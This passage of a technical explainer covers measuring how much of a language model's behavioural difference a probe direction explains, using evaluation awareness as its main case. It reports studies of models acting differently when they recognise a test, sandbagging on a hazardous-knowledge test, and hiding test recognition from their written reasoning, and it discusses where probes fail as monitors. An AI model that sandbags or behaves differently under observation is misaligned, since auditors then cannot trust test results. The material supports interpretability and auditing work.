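# Measuring how much of a model's behavioural difference a single probe direction explains

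## What it means for a direction to explain a difference

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called its internal states, and transforms them through many layers before it produces a word. When researchers record these states for two kinds of input, such as true and false statements, they often find a single direction in the space of states that separates the two kinds. A simple classifier built on such a direction is called a probe. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and safety researchers have built them to detect truthfulness, refusal, flattery and a model's recognition that it is being tested.

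A researcher who has found a direction usually wants to say how much of the difference between the two conditions it explains. That question has at least three answers, which can differ completely. For example, a direction can account for nearly all of the change in a model's internal state but none of the change in its behaviour.

### A model that behaves differently under test

Test recognition is one example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 into a honeypot, a task built with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When a line at the top of the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice admits, and the comparison rests on one environment,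 but the 27-percentage-point drop is a clean behavioural difference because only one line of the prompt changed.

Fable's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot look for a direction behind that drop, but they can do this with open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 of them. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, flat refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% over 2,587 matched pairs of prompts when the same task was worded as hypothetical instead of real. A probe that separates test prompts from deployment prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 (1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance), even on reworded prompts that cut another model's own accuracy at spotting tests from 57.5% to 33.8%. Pushing a model's state along such a direction at a single layer had almost no effect. Pushing at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct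 raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, while random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

These figures come from different models. But even if a single model had both the near-perfect probe and the 5.8-point gap in refusals, we could not tell from the probe's AUROC of 0.98 how much of the gap its direction explains.

### Activations, directions and probes

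A model splits text into tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word, and carries one vector per token position through its layers. Each layer adds its updates to the vector already there, so at any layer the vector equals the starting representation of the text plus everything the earlier components have added. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information.

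An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 entries, and a hundred-token prompt produces 3,200 activations across the model's 32 layers. A researcher therefore has to choose a layer and token position before comparing anything. The *activation difference*, written Δ, is the change in the activation there when the input switches from one condition to the other, either for one matched pair of prompts or averaged over many pairs.

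Single entries of an activation rarely mean much by themselves, which is why researchers work with directions. A *probe direction* u is a vector of length one. Its inner product with an activation h is what one gets by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

u · h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d, where d is the number of entries.

Because u has length one, this number is how far h extends along u's line, and the point at that distance is the projection of h onto the line. Several directions together span a subspace, much as two arrows lying at an angle to each other on a table span the tabletop. The projection of h onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to h, and the rest of h is perpendicular to the subspace.

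*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as an example. If a layer's activation projects far onto the furriness direction, the model represents the input as strongly furry at that layer. The same activation also projects onto thousands of other directions, which is much of the reason it is hard to measure how much of a behavioural difference one direction explains.

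A linear probe scores an input by taking the inner product of its activation with a direction, and classifies it by comparing the score with a threshold. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) build a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They subtract one prompt's last-token activation from the other's, average the 16 differences and scale the result to length one to get the probe's direction. When tested on distinguishing real user conversations from items in an honesty benchmark, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models.

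Other groups start from larger labelled sets. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses 200 testing items and 200 deployment items. One deployment item is a request for "an enthusiastic article about the pet industry".

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a probe scores a random example of one condition above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.98 means the probe orders 98% of such pairs correctly. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it, and it stays at 1 however small the gap between the conditions becomes, as long as their scores don't overlap. It therefore doesn't measure how large the separation is compared with everything else that changed inside the model, or whether later layers use it.

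### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to word vectors from 2013, in which the step from "queen" to "king" roughly matched the step from "woman" to "man". The strong form of the hypothesis is that models represent all their features this way. It has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, though Lee and colleagues object, with some justification, that almost nothing could refute it.

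Truth is one of the better-supported cases. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that true and false statements separate along clear axes in the larger LLaMA-2 models, and that intervening on the model's state could make it treat false statements as true. They also compared ways of finding the direction. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gave a probe about as accurate as the alternatives, but its direction had more influence on the model's output.

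The linear representation hypothesis also has versions that concern different things, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses for a related reason. Lee and colleagues describe three versions from Park and co-workers. The first holds that the differences between paired inputs all lie in a shared subspace, the second that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third that adding a vector can change it. Park's group proved that the three coincide under a suitable inner product, but only for a model's last layer. Most probes are used on the middle layers, where there is no guarantee that a direction good for one purpose is good for the others.

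### Three questions inside "explains"

The *projection share* measures how much of the activation difference Δ lies along the direction or in the subspace. It is the squared length of that part of Δ divided by the squared length of Δ.

Prompts differ in topic, length, tone and much else, whether or not they look like tests. A *variance share* is the fraction of this variation that lies along the direction. It means little unless one specifies whether the variation is measured among all examples pooled or among examples of the same condition.

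A direction's *effect share* measures how much it contributes to a difference in behaviour. The *total effect* is the change in some measured output, such as the refusal rate, when the whole input switches condition. The effect share is the change produced by swapping only the part of the state that lies along the direction, divided by a stated reference such as the total effect. Measuring it requires intervening on the model while it runs.

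An invented model with three internal dimensions shows how much the answers can differ. Switching from deployment prompts to test prompts shifts the first coordinate by 10, because test prompts have a different layout, and the second by 1, because the model detects the test. The third coordinate follows the topic, so it varies widely between prompts, but its average is the same in both conditions. Only the second coordinate affects whether the model refuses.

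The layout direction then accounts for 100 of the 101 units of squared length in Δ, about 99%, but the entire effect on refusals comes from the test direction, which accounts for the other 1%. Most of the variation among prompts lies along the topic direction, which contributes to neither Δ nor the difference in refusals. If the first two coordinates vary little within each condition, a probe along either one reaches an AUROC of 1.

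Real models show the same kind of gap. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Their chosen probe separated test from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816. Adding probe directions to the model's state as it ran (steering) recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt suggesting deployment recovered 83%.

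*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied models that give up an answer under pressure. In one small model, a direction carried statistically significant information about when this would happen, but removing it changed nothing. The paper suggests that the probe was too weak, since only the direction with the best probe score of the three tested had an effect, a drop of 4.8 points in changed answers. Even strong probes can mislead, however. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features a truth probe weights most are largely different from those that drive the model's answer.

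A direction can also steer a behaviour without predicting it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Steering with the most effective direction raised the rate of the sign from 5.0% to 40.8% on a set of harmful requests. Used as a probe just before the model began to reason, the same direction predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.485 over four benchmarks, no better than chance.

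The steering result can't be converted into a share of the effect. A line in the system prompt stating that this was an evaluation raised the rate by 89.3 points, to 94.3%, and steering raised it by 35.8 points, or 40% as much. But that percentage depends on the steering strength and layers, which the experimenters chose. Calculating an effect share requires the value that the model's own state would have taken in the other condition.

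Variance also misleads by favouring simple features. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen (2025) argues that variance-based analyses do this because networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they compute both. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) had earlier speculated that the most interesting signals in brains might sit in low-variance components. A small variance share is therefore weak evidence that a direction does not matter.

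### Why an auditor needs the number

Test awareness, which most papers call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Auditors worry about it partly because it allows sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Other behaviours raise the same measurement problem. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes the answer less accurate. Refusal is declining a request, and over-refusal is declining a harmless one, often because it resembles a harmful one. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data, such as code with deliberate security holes.

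Developers already publish how often test awareness occurs. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card includes almost nothing about how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. The effect can differ between models. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), suppressing test awareness made some models safer, while Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks twice as often. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested. Auditors can't rely on such mentions to detect test awareness, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was "not always verbalized".

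An auditor can use a direction to monitor a behaviour or to change it, and the two uses require different evidence. Monitoring requires the score along the direction to change whenever the behaviour is about to occur, and Donnelly and colleagues' best steering direction would fail at this. Changing the behaviour by removing or overwriting the direction requires most of the effect to run through it, and Nguyen and colleagues' probe directions did badly on this. Barez and colleagues point out that even a direction that successfully steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only structure that carries refusal, or the whole of it. If an auditor removes a direction with an effect share of 30% and concludes that the model now behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, most of the behavioural difference is still unaccounted for.

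The direction may also represent the wrong concept. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and naming the correct objective had the opposite effect from naming a false one. A probe that perfectly separates tests from deployment could miss most of a gap like that, because the results depended on the model's idea of what the test was measuring.

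## Building the contrast and choosing the direction

The activation difference Δ depends on which prompts a researcher compares. If the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are chat messages, Δ includes every difference between the two formats, and the researcher can't isolate the model's recognition of a test using those prompts alone. The researcher then has to choose a direction, and the one that best detects a concept is usually not the one along which activations move when the concept changes.

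### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two prompts that differ only in the condition under study. Write Δᵢ for the activation difference of pair number i.

Averaging the paired differences Δᵢ gives the same vector as subtracting the two means, so pairing changes only which prompts go into the formula. With two unrelated sets of prompts, a topic that is more common in one set shifts that set's mean and ends up in Δ. In matched pairs, every topic occurs equally often on both sides, so its contribution cancels.

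This works only for contributions that simply add up. If a model represents signs that it is being tested differently in chemistry questions than in requests for poems, the Δᵢ point in different directions, and their average may describe neither kind of prompt well. The spread of the individual Δᵢ is worth checking before relying on their mean.

Pairs can isolate a concept even where ordinary data cannot. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained image classifiers on pictures that always showed land birds against land and water birds against water. Bird type and background could not be separated using those pictures alone. To isolate the background, the group placed 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaged the 64 differences in activation. Each pair shows the same bird,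 so the bird cancels and the average gives a background direction, without needing labels for the type of bird.

Text is harder to edit this cleanly. Adding a statement that the prompt comes from an evaluator gives two prompts that differ by only one sentence, but the resulting direction may represent being told about an evaluation rather than inferring it from the task. Rewriting the whole prompt to look like a test is more realistic but also changes its length, layout and tone.

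### Layer and token position

Both activations in a pair must come from the same layer and from comparable token positions. Most studies use the last token of the prompt, because each position in these models can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last one has access to the whole prompt. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared this with taking the maximum over all tokens and found that the last token separated the conditions better for both truthfulness and sentiment in three models. If the two prompts end in different words, Δ also includes the difference between those words. Ending both prompts with the same phrase avoids this.

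A probe can also pick up position in less obvious ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had models reason step by step, then copied single activations from that reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes distinguished the two with a mean AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating an activation's position. To check for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels.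 The controls reached only 0.55, so position accounts for little of the result.

Choosing the layer with the highest score and then reporting that score overstates the result, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly luck. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, at about 44% of each model's depth, and tried ten depths only afterwards. The average AUROC at their layer was within 0.004 of the best. The choice of layer may matter more for other concepts, and directions for truth in particular change from layer to layer.

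The scale of activations also differs between models. At the chosen layers, a typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. The length of Δ therefore can't be compared directly across models, which is one reason to work with shares.

### Crossing the concept with format

When a concept and a format usually occur together, the remedy is to build all four combinations of the two. For test awareness these are tests in benchmark format, tests in casual format, deployment prompts in benchmark format and deployment prompts in casual format. Write TB, TC, DB and DC for the average activations in these four cells. Two averages then separate the influences:

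effect of the test = ½[(TB − DB) + (TC − DC)]

effect of the format = ½[(TB − TC) + (DB − DC)].

The usual contrast compares benchmark questions with chat messages, TB − DC, which equals the sum of the test effect and the format effect. In the previous section's invented model, where format moves the first coordinate by 10 and test recognition moves the second by 1, this contrast gives (10, 1, 0). The crossed design separates the two effects, giving (0, 1, 0) for the test and (10, 0, 0) for the format.

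The four cells can also be used to check whether the test has the same effect in both formats. If it does, TB − DB equals TC − DC. A large gap between these differences means that no single direction represents "being tested" across formats, and that the average of the two differences describes neither format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this design to probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark-format tests came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of exam-style questions. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the third cell, the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. It was told to keep the original task and not to present it as an evaluation. The casual tests were the opening turns of dialogues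 in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. To rule out length as an explanation, Devbunova sampled messages to match the questions' length distribution, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. DeepSeek-V3 had also included answers in some of its rewritten questions, and Devbunova removed them. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before this step and 94–95% afterwards, so the answers had masked part of the format effect.

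The table gives the percentage of prompts in each cell that a logistic-regression probe at layer 24 classified as tests.

| Probe trained on | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast (first and third columns) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast detects format. It classified nearly all ordinary requests as tests once they had answer options, and none of the casual tests. Results were almost identical at the other layers Devbunova reports. When the chat messages were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formal language was not the cause.

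The second row is weaker evidence than the first, although it appears to support a real test direction. The opening turn of a MuTual dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, so a probe that classifies every one of them as a test is probably detecting the style of MuTual dialogues. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-format deployment prompts and none of the benchmark questions, so a probe could get all four cells right by recognising the source of the text. Devbunova also found that the four-cell probe classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are safety benchmarks. A probe that had isolated the concept of a test should have classified at least some of them as tests.

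Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are stand-ins, and doesn't claim that models lack test awareness. A stronger version of the design would fill each cell from several sources and test the probe on sources not used to train it. This version would also suit other concepts, such as sandbagging.

### Three ways to calculate a direction

Once the contrast is in place, the simplest direction is the difference of means itself, scaled to length one:

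u = Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = μ₁ − μ₀

and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations in the two conditions. It takes no account of how much activations vary within each condition.

Logistic regression fits a weight vector w and an offset b to predict the condition of each example:

probability of condition 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Fitting adjusts w and b until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The probe direction is w scaled to length one.

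Fisher's discriminant looks for the direction along which the gap between the conditions is largest compared with the scatter inside them. Let Σ be the within-condition covariance, a table whose entry in row j and column k measures how coordinates j and k vary together among examples of the same condition. Fisher's direction maximises

(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw),

and the solution is w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ, the inverse of the covariance times the mean difference. If both conditions follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other way of scoring examples gives a higher AUROC, and logistic regression arrives at the same direction given enough data.

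Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and a typical study has fewer examples than that. Along some directions, the examples then don't vary at all within their conditions, so Σ has no inverse. The standard fix is to add a small number λ to each diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. Logistic regression requires a similar choice of penalty strength. Two groups can therefore train a linear probe on identical data and get different directions, so researchers who report how much a probe direction explains should also report how they regularised the probe.

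### Why a probe's weights can point away from the difference

Brain-imaging researchers encountered this problem earlier, when training classifiers on recordings from many sensors. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows with a simple example that a sensor can have a large weight without responding to the task. Suppose one sensor records the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first. This gives weights of (1, −1), so the second sensor's weight is as large as the first's even though it records none of the signal.

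Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal, and contrast them with a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each sensor. Here the pattern is (1, 0). *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses the same numbers to show how the weights depend on the noise. The heartbeat noise lies along (1, 1), and the best weights have to be perpendicular to it, so in this example the noise alone determines which line the probe's weights lie on. Changing the signal's direction only changes the weights' length.

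A pattern can be calculated from a filter. It is the covariance of the activations, taken over all examples from both conditions, times the weights:

a ∝ Cov(h) w.

Entry by entry, this measures how much each coordinate varies together with the probe's score. For Fisher's discriminant the result is particularly simple. If a fraction π of the examples belong to condition 1, the overall covariance is the within-condition covariance plus a term for the gap between the means, Cov(h) = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying by w = Σ⁻¹Δ gives

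Cov(h) Σ⁻¹Δ = [1 + π(1 − π) ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ] Δ.

The bracket is a scalar, so the pattern of Fisher's discriminant is the difference of means, up to scale. Fel and colleagues describe the filter as the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation, and the pattern as the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept. The two point in the same direction if activations vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, they do so only if Δ is an eigenvector of the covariance.

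#### A two-dimensional example

Haufe and colleagues also give a case with two coordinates that one can check by hand. The means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so Δ = (3, 0) and only the first coordinate differs between the conditions. Within each condition the first coordinate has a variance of 1.02 and the second a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. Fisher's direction is then

Σ⁻¹Δ = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 ≈ (7.1, 14.3),

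where 0.063 is the determinant of Σ. This is the direction (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the coordinate that carries no information about the condition.

The reason is that the two coordinates have negative covariance within each condition. When the second coordinate is one unit above its average, the first tends to be two units below its own. Adding twice the second coordinate to the first cancels that part of the noise, which reduces the variance of the score from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the gap between the conditions at 3. If the distributions are normal, the AUROC rises from 0.98 for the first coordinate alone to more than 0.999 for the combination.

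We need the overall covariance to recover the pattern. With equally many examples in each condition, the gap between the means adds 2.25 to the first variance, raising it to 3.27. Multiplying the overall covariance matrix by the weights gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0), which points in the same direction as Δ.

The better probe explains less of the difference. The near-perfect probe, (1, 2), has a projection share of 20%, which is the square of the cosine of its angle with Δ (0.45). The first coordinate is the worse probe but has a share of 100%.

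The distinction also matters for interventions. If a researcher removes the component along (1, 2) from every activation, the means still differ by (2.4, −1.2), and a new probe trained on what remains reaches an AUROC of about 0.97. If the researcher removes the first coordinate instead, the means coincide and a linear probe performs at chance. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that removing a single direction eliminates all linearly readable information about a concept only if the subtracted vector lies along the pattern.

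#### The gap in language models

In real models the angle between filter and pattern is even wider than in this example. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights, the pattern and the difference of means for 150 logistic-regression probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models.

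The 0.99 is not very surprising, because the pattern of a Fisher discriminant equals the difference of means by algebra, and Mehrafarin and Konstas calculated all three vectors on each probe's own training data. It mainly confirms that these logistic probes behave much like Fisher's discriminant in this respect. The 0.30 and 0.23 are more informative, because the algebra doesn't determine how far the weights should be from the pattern. They imply that a typical probe direction contains only about 9% of the squared length of Δ in Llama and 5% in Qwen, even though the probes work.

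The weights were also less stable than the pattern or the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median cosine between these versions was 0.82 for the weights in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. It was 0.99 for the pattern and for the difference of means. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on completely separate questions would probably agree less.

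### Directions between the best probe and the difference of means

A researcher doesn't have to pick one extreme or the other. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family that runs between them:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w(λ) is the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the correction for noise grows. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-condition variance per coordinate, since raw values can't be compared between models. At the small end the family doesn't quite reach Fisher's discriminant, because with so few examples Σ has no inverse. The limit there is the part of Δ lying in directions where the training examples don't vary within their conditions.

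They took 14 directions from this family in each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out examples, and for steering by how far it shifted the model towards true answers over false ones, or positive words over negative ones.

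One steering direction can look more effective than another just because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the strengths where their side effects reached the same small, fixed value. They measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions when they steered it on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

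The best probes all lay near λ = τ and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best much closer to the difference of means, with λ between 10 and 316 times τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when their side effects were equal.

The difference of means has a low AUROC here, whereas Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as the alternatives. They used short, uniform factual statements. TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews vary much more in content and style, so there is probably more noise to cancel.

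To see whether the split depended on their choice of layer, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 cases, the range of best steering directions lay at or beyond the range of best probes, on the side towards the difference of means. Neighbouring layers of one model have much in common, so the 60 cases aren't independent, but the result is consistent. It also held when they varied the side-effect budget between a quarter and four times its original value.

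The exact best steering direction is much less certain. For sentiment, intermediate directions at first steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, and the best probe did about as well as the difference of means. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both probing and steering, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. A mismatch between the text used to find a direction and the text used to steer with it can evidently produce what looks like a finding about geometry.

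The assumption that only the component of a push along Δ affects behaviour explains most of these curves. The steering effect of w(λ) relative to that of Δ should then be the cosine between the two directions, multiplied by how much harder one can push along w(λ) within the same budget. At λ = τ the cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46 and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the best probe should steer weakly. For truthfulness in Llama, its predicted effect was 38% of that of Δ, and its measured effect was 21%. At 10τ both were 74%.

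In Gemma, however, the prediction was too low throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's Δ that neither helps to detect the concept nor steers the model. If so, a direction could account for much of Gemma's activation difference and still have little effect on its behaviour.

Image models show a similar trade-off. Fel and colleagues used a different family of directions, which maximise R² × V^γ. R² is the squared correlation between an activation's position along the direction and the concept, and V is the variance along the direction. With γ = 0, only prediction counts, and the result is Fisher's discriminant. With γ = 1, the product equals a quarter of the squared mean gap along the direction, which is largest along Δ. As γ grows further, the direction turns towards the axis of greatest variance, regardless of what that axis represents.

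They trained bird classifiers with a penalty for relying on the background, using directions from across this family, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Fisher's discriminant gave only about 61–63%. Accuracy rose as the direction moved towards the difference of means, stayed roughly level for γ between 1 and 2, and then fell. Because a range of directions around the difference of means worked about equally well, replacing it with a probe's weights is a serious problem but a small departure from it is not.

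### Circularity and independent directions

For a share of the activation difference, a direction of the pattern type is the natural choice, since it describes how activations move. The obvious candidate is the difference of means, but it can't be used on the data that produced it. If u = Δ/‖Δ‖, the projection share is

(u·Δ)² / ‖Δ‖² = ‖Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖² = 1.

The answer is 100% for any prompts, model and concept, and it would still be 100% if you shuffled the labels at random and recalculated Δ.

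Switching to a probe's pattern makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't solve it. With the cosine of 0.99 that Mehrafarin and Konstas measured, a pattern from the same data would have a projection share of about 98%, but that would be almost no evidence about whether the direction represents the intended concept. The direction has to come from other data or another hypothesis, and the possible sources differ in what they rule out.

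The easiest option is to split the prompts in half and calculate the direction on one half and Δ on the other. The share is then no longer 100% by construction, and sampling error becomes visible. Suppose each half has 16 pairs, and the mean squared distance of the individual Δᵢ from their true mean is 16 times the squared length of that mean. Averaging 16 pairs leaves an error about as large as the true mean itself. If the noise is spread over thousands of dimensions, the two estimates have a cosine of about 0.5, and the projection share is near 25% even though both halves have the same true direction. With enough pairs, the share approaches 100% again. But a high share between halves shows only that Δ is reproducible, and Δ will include a reproducible format effect if every test prompt in both halves is a multiple-choice question.

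A direction from a different dataset is a much stronger test. One could calculate a test direction from casual prompts and measure its share of Δ in benchmark-format prompts, or build it from explicit statements about who is asking, as Heidari and colleagues did, and apply it to test prompts without such statements. A low share by itself is ambiguous, because the direction may be wrong or most of Δ may be unrelated to the concept. It therefore helps to also calculate the share for a direction that represents the suspected confound, such as format.

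Probes trained on another dataset are often available and are useful for monitoring, but their weights should be converted into a pattern before they are used for a projection share. The conversion should use the covariance of the data the probe was trained on. The covariance of the new data includes the gap between the new means, so using it would bring the new Δ back into the direction.

Sparse autoencoders can supply directions without labels. They are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, where each vector ideally stands for one concept. Fel and colleagues point out that they contain both filters and patterns. The encoder, which calculates how strongly each concept is present, acts as a filter, and the decoder, which holds the dictionary vectors, supplies the patterns. The decoder vector is the one to use for a projection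 share. The measurement becomes circular again if a researcher searches the dictionary's thousands of vectors for the one closest to Δ, because this fits the direction to Δ. Choosing the vector on a separate set of prompts avoids the problem.

Distributed alignment search instead chooses a direction by its effect on behaviour. It swaps the component along a candidate direction between two runs of the model and adjusts the direction until the output changes as hypothesised. Because the method doesn't fit the direction to Δ, a high projection share would be informative. The researcher needs new prompts to measure the effect share, because the search has already maximised the effect on the training prompts.

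Even careful splits leave the final test partly dependent on the data used to find the direction. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions on one part of the data, chose the best steering direction on a second and confirmed it on a third. For truthfulness, all three parts came from TruthfulQA so, as they note, the results can't show whether a gain came from a better truth direction or from fitting that dataset's peculiarities.

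## Computing the share of the average difference inside the subspace

Given an activation difference Δ and a direction or subspace from independent data, the projection share takes one line to calculate:

projection share = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖².

P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ. For a single direction with unit vector u, the formula becomes (u·Δ)² / ‖Δ‖², the squared cosine of the angle between u and Δ.

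If the average difference is Δ = (3, 4, 0) and the probe direction is u = (1, 0, 0), the squared length of Δ is 9 + 16 = 25. The part along u contributes 9, so its share is 36%. The other 64% is perpendicular to u. The two shares add up to 100% only because the formula uses squared lengths. The unsquared lengths of the two parts are 60% and 80% of the length of Δ, which add up to 140%.

Some papers report the unsquared ratio. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an evaluation prompt's activation lies in the subspace of the fine-tuning prompts. Its "projection fraction" is the length of the activation's projection onto that subspace divided by the length of the activation, so a value of 0.6 corresponds to a share of 0.6² = 0.36.

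Squaring the cosine between a direction and a difference vector gives the share of the difference's squared length that lies along the direction. Heidari and colleagues compared test-awareness directions across the training stages of the Olmo3 models. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the later ones in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, so it accounts for 52% and 69% of the squared length of the later differences. Every direction came from the same 16 prompt pairs, so quirks of those prompts affect them all and probably raise these shares.

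The share of the average difference can be very different from the average of the individual shares. If one pair gives (3, 4, 0) and another gives (3, −4, 0), u has a share of 36% in each. Their average is (3, 0, 0), because the second coordinates cancel, and u has a share of 100% in that average. The share of the average describes the systematic change between conditions, while the average share describes a typical pair. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports average shares for the way activations change when the same maths problem appears in another language.

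### Choosing how to measure length

The share depends on the units of each coordinate. If the activations have within-condition standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 along the three coordinates, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns Δ into (1, 4, 0), and the first coordinate's share falls from 36% to 1/17, about 6%. With standard deviations of 1, 4 and 1, Δ becomes (3, 1, 0) and the share rises to 90%.

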